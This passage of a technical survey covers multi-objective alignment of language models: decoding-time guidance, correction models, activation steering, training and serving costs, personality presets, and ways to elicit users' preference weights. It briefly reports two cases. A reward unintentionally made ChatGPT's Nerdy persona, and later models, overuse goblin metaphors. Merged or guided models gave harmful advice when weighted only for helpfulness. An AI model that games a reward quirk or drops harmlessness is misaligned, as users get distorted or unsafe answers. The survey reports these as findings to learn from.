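Guidance for accuracy reduced engagement, by about a fifth in tutoring, but guidance for engagement did not reduce accuracy. Shen and colleagues' claim that guidance leaves other objectives close to their original levels is therefore too strong.

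MAHALO also includes a training method that gives one shared model a separate output layer for each objective. During generation, the model combines the layers' predictions according to the weights, much as MOD combines the predictions of separate models. In mathematics, this raised engagement from 0.50 to 0.87 but accuracy only from 0.71 to 0.72. Adding guidance for accuracy raised accuracy to 0.80, with engagement at 0.86.

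Shen and colleagues conclude that guidance suits objectives that can be checked automatically, while subjective ones benefit mainly from training. Their mathematics results fit this conclusion, but their human-values results don't. On human values, guidance for honesty alone gave scores of 0.64 for helpfulness, 0.47 for honesty and 0.34 for truthfulness, at least as high as the trained model's 0.64, 0.37 and 0.25. But trained reward models were used both to guide and to grade these answers, which may have favoured guidance.

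### Correcting a finished answer

A second model can also rewrite the first model's answer. In *MetaAligner* (2024), Yang, Liu and colleagues train a corrector model to improve answers on objectives named in its prompt. They use pairs of answers with a separate preference label for each objective. If answer 1 is better on honesty and helpfulness, the corrector is given answer 2 with an instruction to improve those two qualities, and learns to produce answer 1. For the objectives on which answer 2 is better, the two answers swap roles. The corrector needs only the text of an answer, so it works with models whose parameters are not public.

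GPT-4 compared the final answers with those in the original datasets. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with Llama 2 7B as the first model, a 7-billion-parameter corrector won 80.8% of comparisons on average, against 63.8% for MORLHF and 69.0% for MODPO. A simpler baseline is to ask the first model to revise its own answer. Llama 2 70B won 74.1% on the dialogue data this way and 87.6% with the same corrector. On UltraFeedback, the corrector's lead over self-revision was smaller (63.9% to 57.8%), and self-revision was better on helpfulness.

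MetaAligner can handle objectives it was not trained on. Yang and colleagues added six new ones, such as being specific, factual or readable, by describing them in the prompt. With the 7-billion-parameter corrector, win rates rose by 25 points for being specific and 14.5 points for being factual. Adding fairness made some answers less readable and less factual.

However, MetaAligner can add objectives but can't finely reweight them, because it has no preference weights and an objective is either in the list or not. Its benefit also tended to shrink as the model it corrected got stronger, and the smallest corrector made Claude 3 Sonnet's answers slightly less harmless. A small corrector could easily make a current leading model's answers worse.

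### Objectives described in words

MATO, the method from the prompting comparison, combines natural-language objectives with numerical weights and needs no training. It runs the base model once with a prompt that describes only objective k and once without it. The reward for a token is

β · log(probability with the description / probability without it).

If adding "keep it brief" to the prompt doubles a token's probability, the token gets a brevity reward of about 0.69β. The base model replaces separate specialist models, so the reward is only as good as the base model's interpretation of the description.

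MATO also adjusts the weights as the answer develops. If R_k is the total reward on objective k so far, the new weight is proportional to

(initial weight) · exp(−R_k / τ),

where τ controls how far the weights can move. Suppose the initial weights are equal, τ is 1, and the answer so far has a total of 2 on helpfulness and 1 on brevity. The weights become 0.27 and 0.73, so brevity counts more for the next token. MATO multiplies the objective-specific predictions, raised to these powers, by the prediction from a prompt that lists all the objectives. It then takes 80 small calculation steps that push the probabilities further in the direction of the instructions.

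The adjustment helps neglected objectives. With Qwen3-8B, the lowest of each answer's four grades averaged 3.42 under MATO, compared with 3.23 under plain instructions. But the adjustment can work against the user's weights. If the user chose weights of 0.9 and 0.1, they become equal once the first objective leads by 2.2 points in total reward. Rewards add up over the whole answer, so this lead may develop quickly.

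MATO nevertheless gave a better-spread front for helpfulness and humour than the other methods that need no training. For the two larger models, its average grade was only 0.02 to 0.05 points higher than that of OPAD, the best of these other methods. In a smaller test with Qwen3-0.6B, removing both the weight adjustment and the extra steps lowered the average from 2.99 to 2.73. Mixing prompted predictions alone was therefore probably no better than putting all the instructions in one prompt.

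### Adding a direction to the internal state

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. To find a direction for brevity, a developer runs the model on short and long answers to the same questions, averages the activations at one layer for each group, and subtracts the long-answer average from the short-answer average. During generation, the developer adds a multiple of this difference to the activations at that layer. A larger multiple pushes the model more strongly towards short answers, and a negative one pushes it towards longer answers.

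Steering can have side effects if the examples differ in more than the intended way. If the short answers are also blunter or leave out warnings, the direction contains those differences too. Combining objectives causes another problem when their directions are not perpendicular. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of −0.5, adding one unit of each moves the activations only half a unit along either. The multiples are therefore not preference weights, and the method has no equivalent of the KL penalty that limits how far the answers can drift. A developer has to choose the multiples by testing the model's answers on every objective, including those the steering was not meant to change.

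## What each method costs in training and use

Fine-tuning uses resources mainly during training, and the finished model takes no more computation to run than the original. Decoding-time methods need less training, or none, but most add computation to every answer. A developer comparing these methods needs to count labels for the new objective, training runs, storage, and computation for each generated token.

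Most methods need about the same amount of labelling, since nearly all of them need a reward. Collecting three judgments on each of 4,918 pairs, the number in the science subset of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, would take about 740 hours at three minutes per judgment. Some methods need more labelling because they require every pair to be labelled on every objective. Gupta and colleagues note that preference data for different objectives usually sit in separate datasets, so these methods can't simply pool them.

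The other three requirements depend on the number of objectives, K, and the number of available weight settings, M. The table gives computation relative to running the base model alone, and g is the size of a guiding model as a fraction of the base model's size.

| Method | Training runs | Stored besides the base model | Computation per token | New objective | New user with known weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
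| Separate fine-tuning | M | M models or adapters | 1 | M new runs | 1 run |
| Distilling specialists | K + M | M students | 1 | 1 specialist, M new students | 1 distillation |
| Weight-conditioned model | 1 | 1 model or adapter | 1 | More training on all objectives | Nothing |
| Merging specialists | K | K specialists | 1 | 1 run, new coefficients | 1 new average |
| Mixing specialists' predictions | K | K specialists | K | 1 run | Nothing |
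| One guide per objective | K small | K guides | 1 + K·g | 1 small run | Nothing |
| One weight-conditioned guide | 1 small | 1 guide | 1 + g | More training of the guide | Nothing |
| Best of n answers | 0 | K reward models | n, plus scoring | 1 reward model | Nothing |
| Instructions in the prompt | 0 | Nothing | 1, plus a longer prompt | 1 sentence | 1 sentence |

Separate fine-tuning takes one run for each of the M weightings offered. With five objectives, a service that offers three presets needs only three runs, fewer than the five needed to train a specialist for each objective. Offering every weighting in steps of 0.1 would take 1,001 runs, which looks impractical compared with training five specialists or one weight-conditioned model.

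Gupta and colleagues trained their weight-conditioned model for two passes through the data and each of two specialists for one pass, so both approaches used about the same amount of training. He and colleagues report that Multi-Objective Control takes about as much compute to train as ordinary single-objective training, and they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one workstation GPU. It is less clear whether a single run of normal length is enough for five or ten objectives.

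### Training a 70-billion-parameter model

When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training takes three times as many, as Thinking Machines show by counting the steps. The model first computes its output, then passes the error back through each weight matrix, and finally works out how each entry of the matrix should change. That gives six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 70 billion parameters,

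pre-training on 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

one supervised pass over 100 million tokens: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The supervised pass uses 1/150,000 as much compute as pre-training. An NVIDIA H100 GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its peak, would need 29 hours to run it. Even 1,001 passes would use less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, but they would still take about 29,000 GPU-hours.

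LoRA reduces the number of training operations by about a third because it skips the last of the three steps for the large matrices. For a square matrix of width d and an adapter of rank r, training takes 2d² + 6dr multiply-adds per token instead of 3d². With d = 8,192 and r = 16, that is 67% as many, so the supervised pass takes 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. These counts leave out the attention calculation, which can become significant with long texts.

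The saving in memory is larger. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model occupies 140 GB. Full fine-tuning also stores a gradient and usually two running averages for every parameter, which add 840 GB at four bytes each. With an adapter, the developer stores them only for the adapter's parameters, which takes a few gigabytes. Thinking Machines estimate that full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many GPUs as running the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it.

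### Why reinforcement learning costs more

A supervised pass uses existing answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to write new ones after each update. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model writes 16 answers of 625 tokens to each of 10,000 prompts, or 100 million tokens in total, and five 7-billion-parameter reward models score every answer.

| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Writing the answers | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
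| Running the reference model for the KL penalty | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Scoring with five reward models | 0.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Updating the model | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Total | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |

Reinforcement learning takes 1.8 times as much compute as a supervised pass over the same number of tokens. But supervised fine-tuning could use just one answer per prompt, or 6.25 million tokens in total, so reinforcement learning takes 29 times as much compute per prompt. It wastes some of that compute on prompts whose answers all get the same reward.

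Writing the answers accounts for only 18% of these operations but usually for a much larger share of the time. The model generates an answer one token at a time, and each step is limited by how fast the GPU can read the parameters from memory. In *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took 91% of the time when training a mathematics model on answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and 84% for a coding model. Everything else had to wait for the longest answers, and the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), generation took 49% of the time with shorter answers typical of a production service, and 58% with longer reasoning. Training for objectives like warmth or brevity is probably closer to these lower figures.

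*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports all the GPU time used to train two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours, while continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation together took 327. Failed attempts took another 775. But a first stage of 150 reinforcement learning steps took only 11 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 33 for the larger. Most of the GPU time was used later, when the models wrote long chains of reasoning, so reinforcement learning may still be practical for a developer whose objective concerns short answers.

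### When an adapter is good enough

LoRA's savings are useful only if the adapter learns as well as the full model would, so it needs enough capacity for the data. A language model's training loss is typically around 1 bit per token, so memorising 100 million tokens takes at most about 100 million bits. Networks can store about 2 bits per parameter after long training. A rank-16 adapter for the 70-billion-parameter model has up to 270 million parameters, so by this rough estimate it could hold about 540 million bits, more than those tokens require.

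In Thinking Machines' 2025 experiments with 14 Llama and Qwen models, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A developer who reuses the old rate may therefore wrongly conclude that LoRA doesn't work. Large batches also hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, and raising the rank didn't help.

Other comparisons are less favourable to adapters. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a 2024 study of code and mathematics with Llama 2 7B, in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 fell short of full fine-tuning. Rank 256 matched full fine-tuning for instruction tuning but not for continued pre-training. In *SRPO* (2026), which trains models to reflect on their mistakes, a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difference of less than one problem.

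*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) provides the closest evidence for human preferences. It describes an experiment that aligned LLaMA-7B using PPO, in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning. An adapter is therefore a sensible first choice for a new objective, and full fine-tuning is worth trying if a higher rank and a properly tuned learning rate both fail.

### Storing and serving many adapters

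A rank-16 adapter for an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix consists of two matrices with 8,192 × 16 entries each, or 262,144 numbers in total. The original matrix has 67.1 million, so the adapter is 0.39% of its size. At that ratio, an adapter for the full 140 GB model takes about 0.55 GB. Storing 66 weight settings (three objectives in steps of 0.1) as full models would take 9.2 TB, while one base model and 66 adapters take 176 GB.

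Adapters also allow users with different settings to share a server. If the developer adds an adapter to the base model's weights, the result runs at the original speed but serves only one setting. The alternative is to keep them separate and calculate

output = Wx + BAx,

where x is the input to the layer. The expensive part, Wx, uses the same W for everyone, so the server can process all users' requests together and then add each user's small correction. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, built an early system of this kind. It keeps all adapters in the computer's main memory and copies to the GPU only those that current requests need. On one A100 GPU with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it handled 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Separate merged copies managed 2.04 requests per second with 5 adapters and ran out of memory with 100. Merging was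 faster only when there was a single adapter.

Throughput held up because only a limited number of adapters were active at any moment. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested many active adapters at once on H100 GPUs, using a recent version of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. With 256 requests in progress, going from 8 to 128 different adapters raised the time per token from 36 to 80 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. This was partly because vLLM reserved GPU work for the whole batch for each adapter, even if the adapter had only a few requests.

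Fixing this raised throughput with 128 adapters to 2.4 times the original, without skipping any of the adapters' calculations. Li and colleagues raised it to 3.0 times by also switching off adapters partway through answers, which reduced accuracy slightly. They tested this on mathematics, database queries, medicine and science. Switching off a harmlessness adapter partway through would be risky, since the rest of the answer would come from a model without that training.

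Rounding users' weights to a few settings therefore takes fewer computing resources than giving everyone a separate adapter. The adapters should also have similar ranks. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) found that mixing ranks slowed servers down, and that placing the adapters better reduced the number of GPUs needed by up to 50%.

With merged specialists, the server does not need to store M adapters. It can compute Wx once, run all K adapters, and add their outputs, weighted by the user's setting. This gives exactly the same result as merging the weights first, without rebuilding the weight matrices for every query. Each rank-16 adapter adds 0.39% to the operations for a square matrix, so five add about 2%. The vLLM measurements suggest that the added time may exceed 2%, though only five different adapters would ever be active.

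### Computation for each generated token

The 70-billion-parameter model uses two operations per parameter to generate a token, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations. The table compares methods for five objectives, with guides and reward models of 7 billion parameters each.

| Method | Operations per token of the answer | Relative to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, merged or weight-conditioned model | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
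| Five adapters combined while running | 1.43 × 10¹¹ | 1.02 |
| One weight-conditioned guide | 1.54 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 |
| Five separate guides | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 1.5 |
| Five full specialists, predictions mixed | 7 × 10¹¹ | 5 |
| Best of four answers, five reward models | 8.4 × 10¹¹ | 6 |

If the five specialists are adapters on one base model, mixing their predictions takes far less memory than mixing five separate models. It still takes five passes through the base model, because each specialist has its own internal state. The server can run those passes together, so generation may take much less than five times as long if the GPU has spare capacity. For best-of-four, replacing the five reward models with one that has five output heads would lower the total compute from 6 to 4.4 times the base model's.

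### When an extra training run pays for itself

Suppose a developer can already get the right balance with a decoding-time method and is considering a training run that would build this balance into the model. The run is worthwhile once the computation it saves exceeds its own cost. Let P be the number of parameters in the model, D the number of training tokens, and f the extra computation per generated token as a fraction of the base model's. Supervised training costs 6PD operations and saves 2Pf on every generated token, so the break-even number of generated tokens is

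T = 6PD / (2Pf) = 3D / f.

The size of the model cancels out. The reinforcement learning run above takes 11 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, so the result is 5.5D/f. The table uses 100 million training tokens and answers of 500 tokens.

| Method replaced | f | Break-even, supervised training | Break-even, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five mixed specialists | 4 | 150,000 answers | 275,000 answers |
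| Five guides | 0.5 | 1.2 million answers | 2.2 million answers |
| One guide | 0.1 | 6 million answers | 11 million answers |

A busy service would pass the first threshold within days, so mixing full specialists makes sense mainly for experiments and for settings that few people use. The threshold for replacing a single guide is much higher, and with separate fine-tuning, each weight setting has to reach it on its own. Replacing one guide with 66 supervised models would take 396 million answers if users were spread evenly over the settings, and more otherwise. With a weight-conditioned model, answers to all users count toward a single threshold.

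Operation counts are an imperfect measure of money, partly because generation often uses GPUs less efficiently than training. If an operation costs twice as much in generation, the supervised thresholds fall by half. Failed runs have the opposite effect because they make training more expensive. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, they added 46% to the reinforcement learning bill. Testing the new model also adds to the cost of a run.

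### The cost of evaluation

Each weight setting can behave differently, so evaluation takes more compute as M grows, even for methods that need only one training run. For one setting, generating a 500-token answer to each of 1,000 test prompts with the 70-billion-parameter model takes 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, which is negligible. Testing all 1,001 settings for five objectives takes 7 × 10¹⁹, more than the supervised pass. If the method mixes five full specialists, the same test takes 3.5 × 10²⁰, more than eight supervised passes. Searching for merge coefficients takes similar compute because each candidate is another model to test.

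Tests that need long answers or repeated samples take far more compute. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports the GPU time needed to run two models for every generated token, as a guided method would. Running one year's AIME with 16 answers per problem took 7.3 to 7.9 GPU-hours, or about one GPU-minute per answer. At 7.6 GPU-hours per setting, 11 settings would take 84 GPU-hours and 66 would take about 500.

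Human judgments are harder to scale. Comparing three objectives at 66 settings, with 100 comparisons per objective at each setting, would require 19,800 human comparisons. At three minutes each, they would take 990 hours, more than the labels for the new reward model took. Most developers will therefore have to rely on automatic scores for most settings and have people check a few.

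## Asking users for their weights

When a model has many users, they are the obvious people to supply the preference weights. The weights are usable only if users understand the objectives, each number refers to a known range of its objective, and the method can accept the weights.

A setting such as "Honesty: 0.3" is hard to understand if the user doesn't know whether honesty means avoiding false statements or admitting uncertainty. The user may also misjudge the range, imagining a choice between truth and lies when the setting only changes how often the model hedges. Methods also accept different inputs. Separately fine-tuned models offer only the settings the developer trained, MetaAligner takes a list of objectives without numbers, and Rewards-in-Context requires target scores. Karouzos and Aletras found that even a weight-conditioned model may not respond to small changes, so a slider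 with 100 positions can offer more precision than the model has.

### Sliders, presets and written descriptions

Sliders let users set the weights directly. Because the weights sum to one, moving one slider has to move the others, and the simplest rule keeps the ratios among the others fixed. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the user raises the first to 0.7, the other two become 0.18 and 0.12. With five objectives, few users could predict how such a change would affect an answer. A developer can help by showing a sample answer at each end of every slider and regenerating a test answer after each change.

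A preset is a named set of weights, such as "Concise" for 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on brevity. The user picks a name or a sample answer without seeing a number. Presets work with every method, including separate fine-tuning, and a developer can test five presets far more thoroughly than 1,001 slider positions. Presets also let the developer prevent users from controlling some objectives. Merged and guided models in earlier experiments gave harmful advice when all the weight was on helpfulness, and a developer can leave that setting out of the presets.

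Users can also describe what they want and have a language model convert the description into weights. Suppose a nurse writes, "Keep it short, but never leave out a dosage warning." To return meaningful weights, the model needs a definition of each objective, with examples of a poor and a good answer. It also needs a rule for objectives the nurse didn't mention, such as humour. Starting from the default weights and changing only those the description covers is safer than setting the rest to zero.

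The second half of the nurse's request, to keep the warning, belongs in the prompt or in a conditional reward, because a weighted sum would drop the warning whenever the gain in brevity was large enough. The developer can convert the description into weights several times to see whether the numbers agree, then show the user the result. The conversion may not be worth doing if the method doesn't need numbers. In Luo and colleagues' tests, plain instructions achieved most of the improvement for the larger models. Experiments would be needed to determine whether converted descriptions give better weights than a user's choices between answers.

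### ChatGPT's personality settings

ChatGPT combines presets with coarse sliders. As of September 2026, OpenAI's help page on personalities lists a default style and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists four characteristics that users can also adjust, namely warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) reports that each could be set to more, less or default when OpenAI introduced them in December 2025. Those settings give 81 combinations, or 567 with the seven base styles.

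These settings aren't preference weights, because a user can ask for more of all four characteristics at once and nothing specifies how much of one to give up for another. OpenAI does try to limit side effects; the settings for less warmth and less enthusiasm are meant to keep the answer's length and completeness the same.

OpenAI says that a personality doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows. It also doesn't apply to everything the model writes, so a user who has chosen Friendly and asks for code should get ordinary code. Saved memories and instructions in the conversation can override the personality, so choosing one may have little visible effect.

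OpenAI hasn't published a full account of how the current settings work. *Shaping your agent's personality*, its developer guide, compares the presets to instructions a developer writes in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message. The best-documented case is a discontinued preset called Nerdy. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI explains that Nerdy used a system prompt describing a playful, enthusiastic mentor, and that reinforcement learning also rewarded this style when the prompt was present.

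The reward favored metaphors about goblins and gremlins, which OpenAI had not intended. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it tended to score answers containing those words higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the other settings.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only with that prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion whether or not the prompt was present. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never offered it, mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. Its supervised training data contained many examples that mentioned them. Weight-conditioned models may have the same risk, because training at one setting can change answers at every other setting.

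A change of model can also disrupt users' settings. In late 2026, TechRadar reported complaints from early users of a merged version of ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes, including one who had lost a carefully built ChatGPT personality. These are individual complaints, but a developer should recheck each preset whenever the underlying model changes.

### Why importance ratings mislead

Decision analysts have long asked people for weights, usually to compare options such as apartments or building sites. They score each option on each attribute, from 0 for the worst available to 100 for the best, then take a weighted sum of the scores. *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility Measurement?* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) shows why these weights depend on the range of options.

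In their example, lowering the rent from $300 to $280 is worth as much to someone as shortening the commute from 15 miles to 5. If the $20 covers 10 points of the rent scale and the 10 miles cover 50 points of the distance scale, rent needs five times the weight of distance. If every available apartment is instead between 5 and 15 miles away, the same 10 miles cover all 100 points of the distance scale, so rent needs ten times the weight, although the person's preferences haven't changed.

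Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people make this adjustment. Students rated the importance of six attributes for apartments and six for natural gas plant sites, before and after the range of one attribute changed. For example, the number of break-ins ran from 0 to 20 a year in one version and from 0 to 15 in the other. Although instructed to take ranges into account, the 20 students who followed the procedure failed to adjust their weights properly. A second experiment doubled one range in a simple choice of cars and asked directly whether the weights should change. Most students said no, but if two attributes start with equal weights and have evenly spaced values, doubling the range of one should raise its weight to 0.67 and lower the other's to 0.33.

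Later studies measured the size of the error with an index that is 0 if people ignore a change in range and 1 if they adjust fully. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found too little adjustment with both methods they tested. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives their average as 0.34 and shows how such errors can affect a decision, using the example of a car buyer who puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost between $15,900 and $16,100, and the cheapest, the Cavalier, is no better than the others on any other attribute. The table is based on Monat's weights and scores, with each attribute scored from 0 to 10.

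| Adjustment for the narrow price range | Weight on price | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Partial (index of 0.62) | 0.51 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Full | 0.18 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Without full adjustment, the Cavalier wins because of a $200 difference. The same could happen if a user says brevity matters most but the model's answers are all between 180 and 200 words long. The system would give up a lot of helpfulness to save at most 20 words.

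### Swing weighting

Swing weighting puts the range into the question. Instead of asking how important brevity is, it asks how much a change from the worst to the best available brevity is worth, compared with the same kind of change in another objective. For a language model, the procedure could work as follows:

1. Show the user a poor and a good answer for each objective, chosen from answers the model actually writes.
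2. Ask the user to imagine an answer that is poor on everything, and to pick the one objective to move from poor to good. This objective gets 100 points.
3. Ask how much moving each of the others would be worth on the same scale.
4. Divide each number by the total.

If helpfulness gets 100 points, brevity 50 and humour 10, the weights are 0.63, 0.31 and 0.06.

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared direct ratings of importance, swing weights, and trade-off questions, which ask how much of one attribute a person would give up for another. Monat reports that the index was 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights, and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions. A later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight in the analytic hierarchy process*, also found swing and trade-off weights more sensitive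 to range than direct ratings. Swing weighting therefore reduces the error but doesn't remove it. In the car example, weights with an index of 0.62 would still select the wrong car.

A trade-off question is a good way to check the weights. The weights above imply that half the range of helpfulness is worth the full range of brevity, so the developer can show the user two answers, one more helpful by half the range and the other briefer by the full range, and ask whether the user likes them equally. But trade-off questions have their own bias. Fischer found that they put more weight on the most important attribute than the other two methods did.

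Monat recommends keeping ordinary importance ratings and instead fixing the scale, so that its ends reflect the best and worst the person can imagine rather than the best and worst of the options at hand. On such a scale, the three car prices would get nearly the same score. Monat also objects to using swing weights with a fixed scale, because this seems to correct for range twice. Combining them would be a mistake only if the question and the scale used different ranges. A developer can avoid this by choosing one fixed range per objective, such as the 5th to the 95th percentile of the reference model's rewards, and using it in both the sample answers and the calculation.

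### Converting stated weights into reward coefficients

A user's weights refer to the range the user saw, while the training or decoding formula multiplies raw rewards. If s_k is the size of that range in reward points, the raw coefficient for objective k is

a_k = (w_k / s_k) / (w₁/s₁ + … + w_K/s_K).

Suppose a user weights two objectives equally, at 0.5 each, and each weight refers to a difference of one standard deviation between answers. The first reward has a standard deviation of 4 and the second 0.4. Dividing each weight by its reward's standard deviation gives 0.5/4 = 0.125 and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. Dividing these by their sum, 1.375, gives raw coefficients of 0.09 and 0.91. One standard deviation of either reward then adds the same 0.36 points to the weighted sum. With raw coefficients of 0.5 each, the first reward would add 2 points and the second only 0.2.

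Dividing by 1.375 also shrinks the combined reward relative to the KL penalty, so the developer has to divide β by 1.375 as well to keep the penalty's relative strength the same.

With swing weights, s_k is the difference in reward between the good and poor sample answers. If the samples differ by 12 points on the first reward and 2 on the second, equal weights become 0.14 and 0.86 instead. If the system already standardises its rewards, as GDPO does during training, the developer should skip the conversion for standard deviations. Applying 0.09 and 0.91 to standardised rewards would give the second objective ten times the influence of the first.

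It is also better to store the raw coefficients than the swing weights. Suppose further training halves the range of brevity in the model's answers but leaves the reward models unchanged. By Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's rule, a user who had equal swing weights should now have 0.67 on helpfulness and 0.33 on brevity, while the raw coefficients stay the same. If the developer saved only the old swing weights and applied them to the new range, brevity would count for twice as much as the user intended.

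### Questions in conversation

A model can also ask users about their preferences before it answers, which makes sense if those preferences change from task to task. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants technical terms in a medical explanation while studying for an exam, but plain language in an emergency. The benchmark therefore gives each simulated user a separate set of preferences for every problem. Each preference has a direction, such as little jargon, and a weight. A language model grades the final answer on each relevant preference, and the overall score is the weighted sum of the grades.

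Li and colleagues took 100 problems from each of 10 existing benchmarks in mathematics, science, logic and social reasoning, and paired each problem with 10 of 100 simulated users. They tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in three conditions: answering with no information about the user, answering after questioning the user for up to five turns, and answering with the user's full list of preferences. The simulated users answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

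When models asked users about their preferences, their answers fit those preferences worse than a generic answer did in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task, or 29%. This happened most often on logic problems, with 11 of the 21 models, and on a set of competition mathematics problems, with 10. Even the best result closed only 40% of the gap between a generic answer and one written with full knowledge of the preferences. The models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average.

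Li and colleagues attribute many of the failures to models asking too few questions, since models that asked more tended to match preferences better. But when they made models ask exactly two, four or eight questions, asking more improved results in social reasoning and worsened them in mathematics and science.

Personalising also made answers less accurate. Average accuracy was 65.2% for generic answers, 61.8% when the model received the preferences and 60.1% when it had to ask for them. Most of the loss came from trying to satisfy the preferences. Accuracy fell by 12.1 points on AIME mathematics problems but rose by 5.4 points on common-sense questions. Li and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics makes models rely on a few ways of solving problems, but they didn't test this.

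The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may ask better questions. The simulated preferences are also uncertain. Language models decided which preferences mattered for each problem. In a check on 20 scenarios, they agreed with the majority of three human annotators only 61.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

These results favour using saved weights by default and asking only when the user's reply could change the answer. In the earlier example, the long answer B has a higher weighted reward than the one-line answer C whenever the weight on helpfulness is above 0.5. If the saved setting and the task suggest a weight between 0.6 and 0.9, a question would waste the user's time. If the weight could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the developer can have the model ask whether the user wants a full explanation or one line. The user's reply should apply only to that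 task, because the same user may want the opposite an hour later.

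## Inferring weights from users' choices

Users who can't assign a numerical weight to brevity can usually say which of two answers they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model predicts choices from rewards, so a developer can also use it in reverse to infer a user's weights from their choices. This avoids the main problem with importance ratings because users compare actual answers instead of having to imagine the range of an objective.

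### What one choice reveals

For two answers to the same prompt, let d_k be the first answer's reward on objective k minus the second's. These differences are the reward contrast. A user with weights w₁ to w_K picks the first answer with probability

σ((w₁·d₁ + … + w_K·d_K) / τ),

where the temperature τ says how consistent the user is. At a low temperature, the user nearly always picks the answer with the higher weighted reward. At a high one, the picks are close to random.

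In the running example, the long answer B scores 2 points higher than the one-line answer C on helpfulness and 2 points lower on brevity. Dividing by the larger difference gives a contrast of +1 on helpfulness and −1 on brevity. Suppose the temperature is 0.5 and the user's weight on helpfulness is initially equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The user chooses B over C, and later makes the same kind of choice again.

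| Weight on helpfulness | Probability at first | Chance of choosing B | Probability after one choice | Probability after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Mean weight | 0.50 | – | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Each update multiplies a weight's probability by the chance that a user with that weight would choose B, then divides by the total. The second choice moves the mean less than the first because it is less surprising. A maximum-likelihood estimate, which takes the weight that makes the observed choices most probable, would jump to 0.8 after the first choice and stay there.

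The developer can't learn about the weights from a pair in which one answer is better by the same amount on both objectives. If the contrast is +1 and +1, for example, a user with any of the three weights picks the better answer 88% of the time. The developer therefore needs pairs in which each answer is better on a different objective.

### Learning the objectives from other users

In the example, the developer already has a reward for each objective. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, a method that learns both the rewards and the weights from users' choices. PReF assumes that a few base rewards, combined in different proportions, can describe everyone's preferences.

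Training starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, recording which answer each user preferred. Singular value decomposition approximates this table using a short list of numbers for each user and another for each pair. A small language model learns to predict each pair's numbers from its text, and further training adjusts the model and the users' numbers together to fit the choices. Starting from random numbers instead made the results much less stable.

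The base rewards have no names, and the data don't determine them uniquely, because different base rewards with different user coefficients can predict the same choices. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the highest- and lowest-scoring answers along each main direction of variation, which produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". The user coefficients can be negative and don't have to sum to one, so a developer can't use them directly as preference weights.

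For a new user, PReF keeps the base rewards fixed and estimates only the coefficients. It chooses questions by keeping track of what the earlier ones have covered, using the matrix

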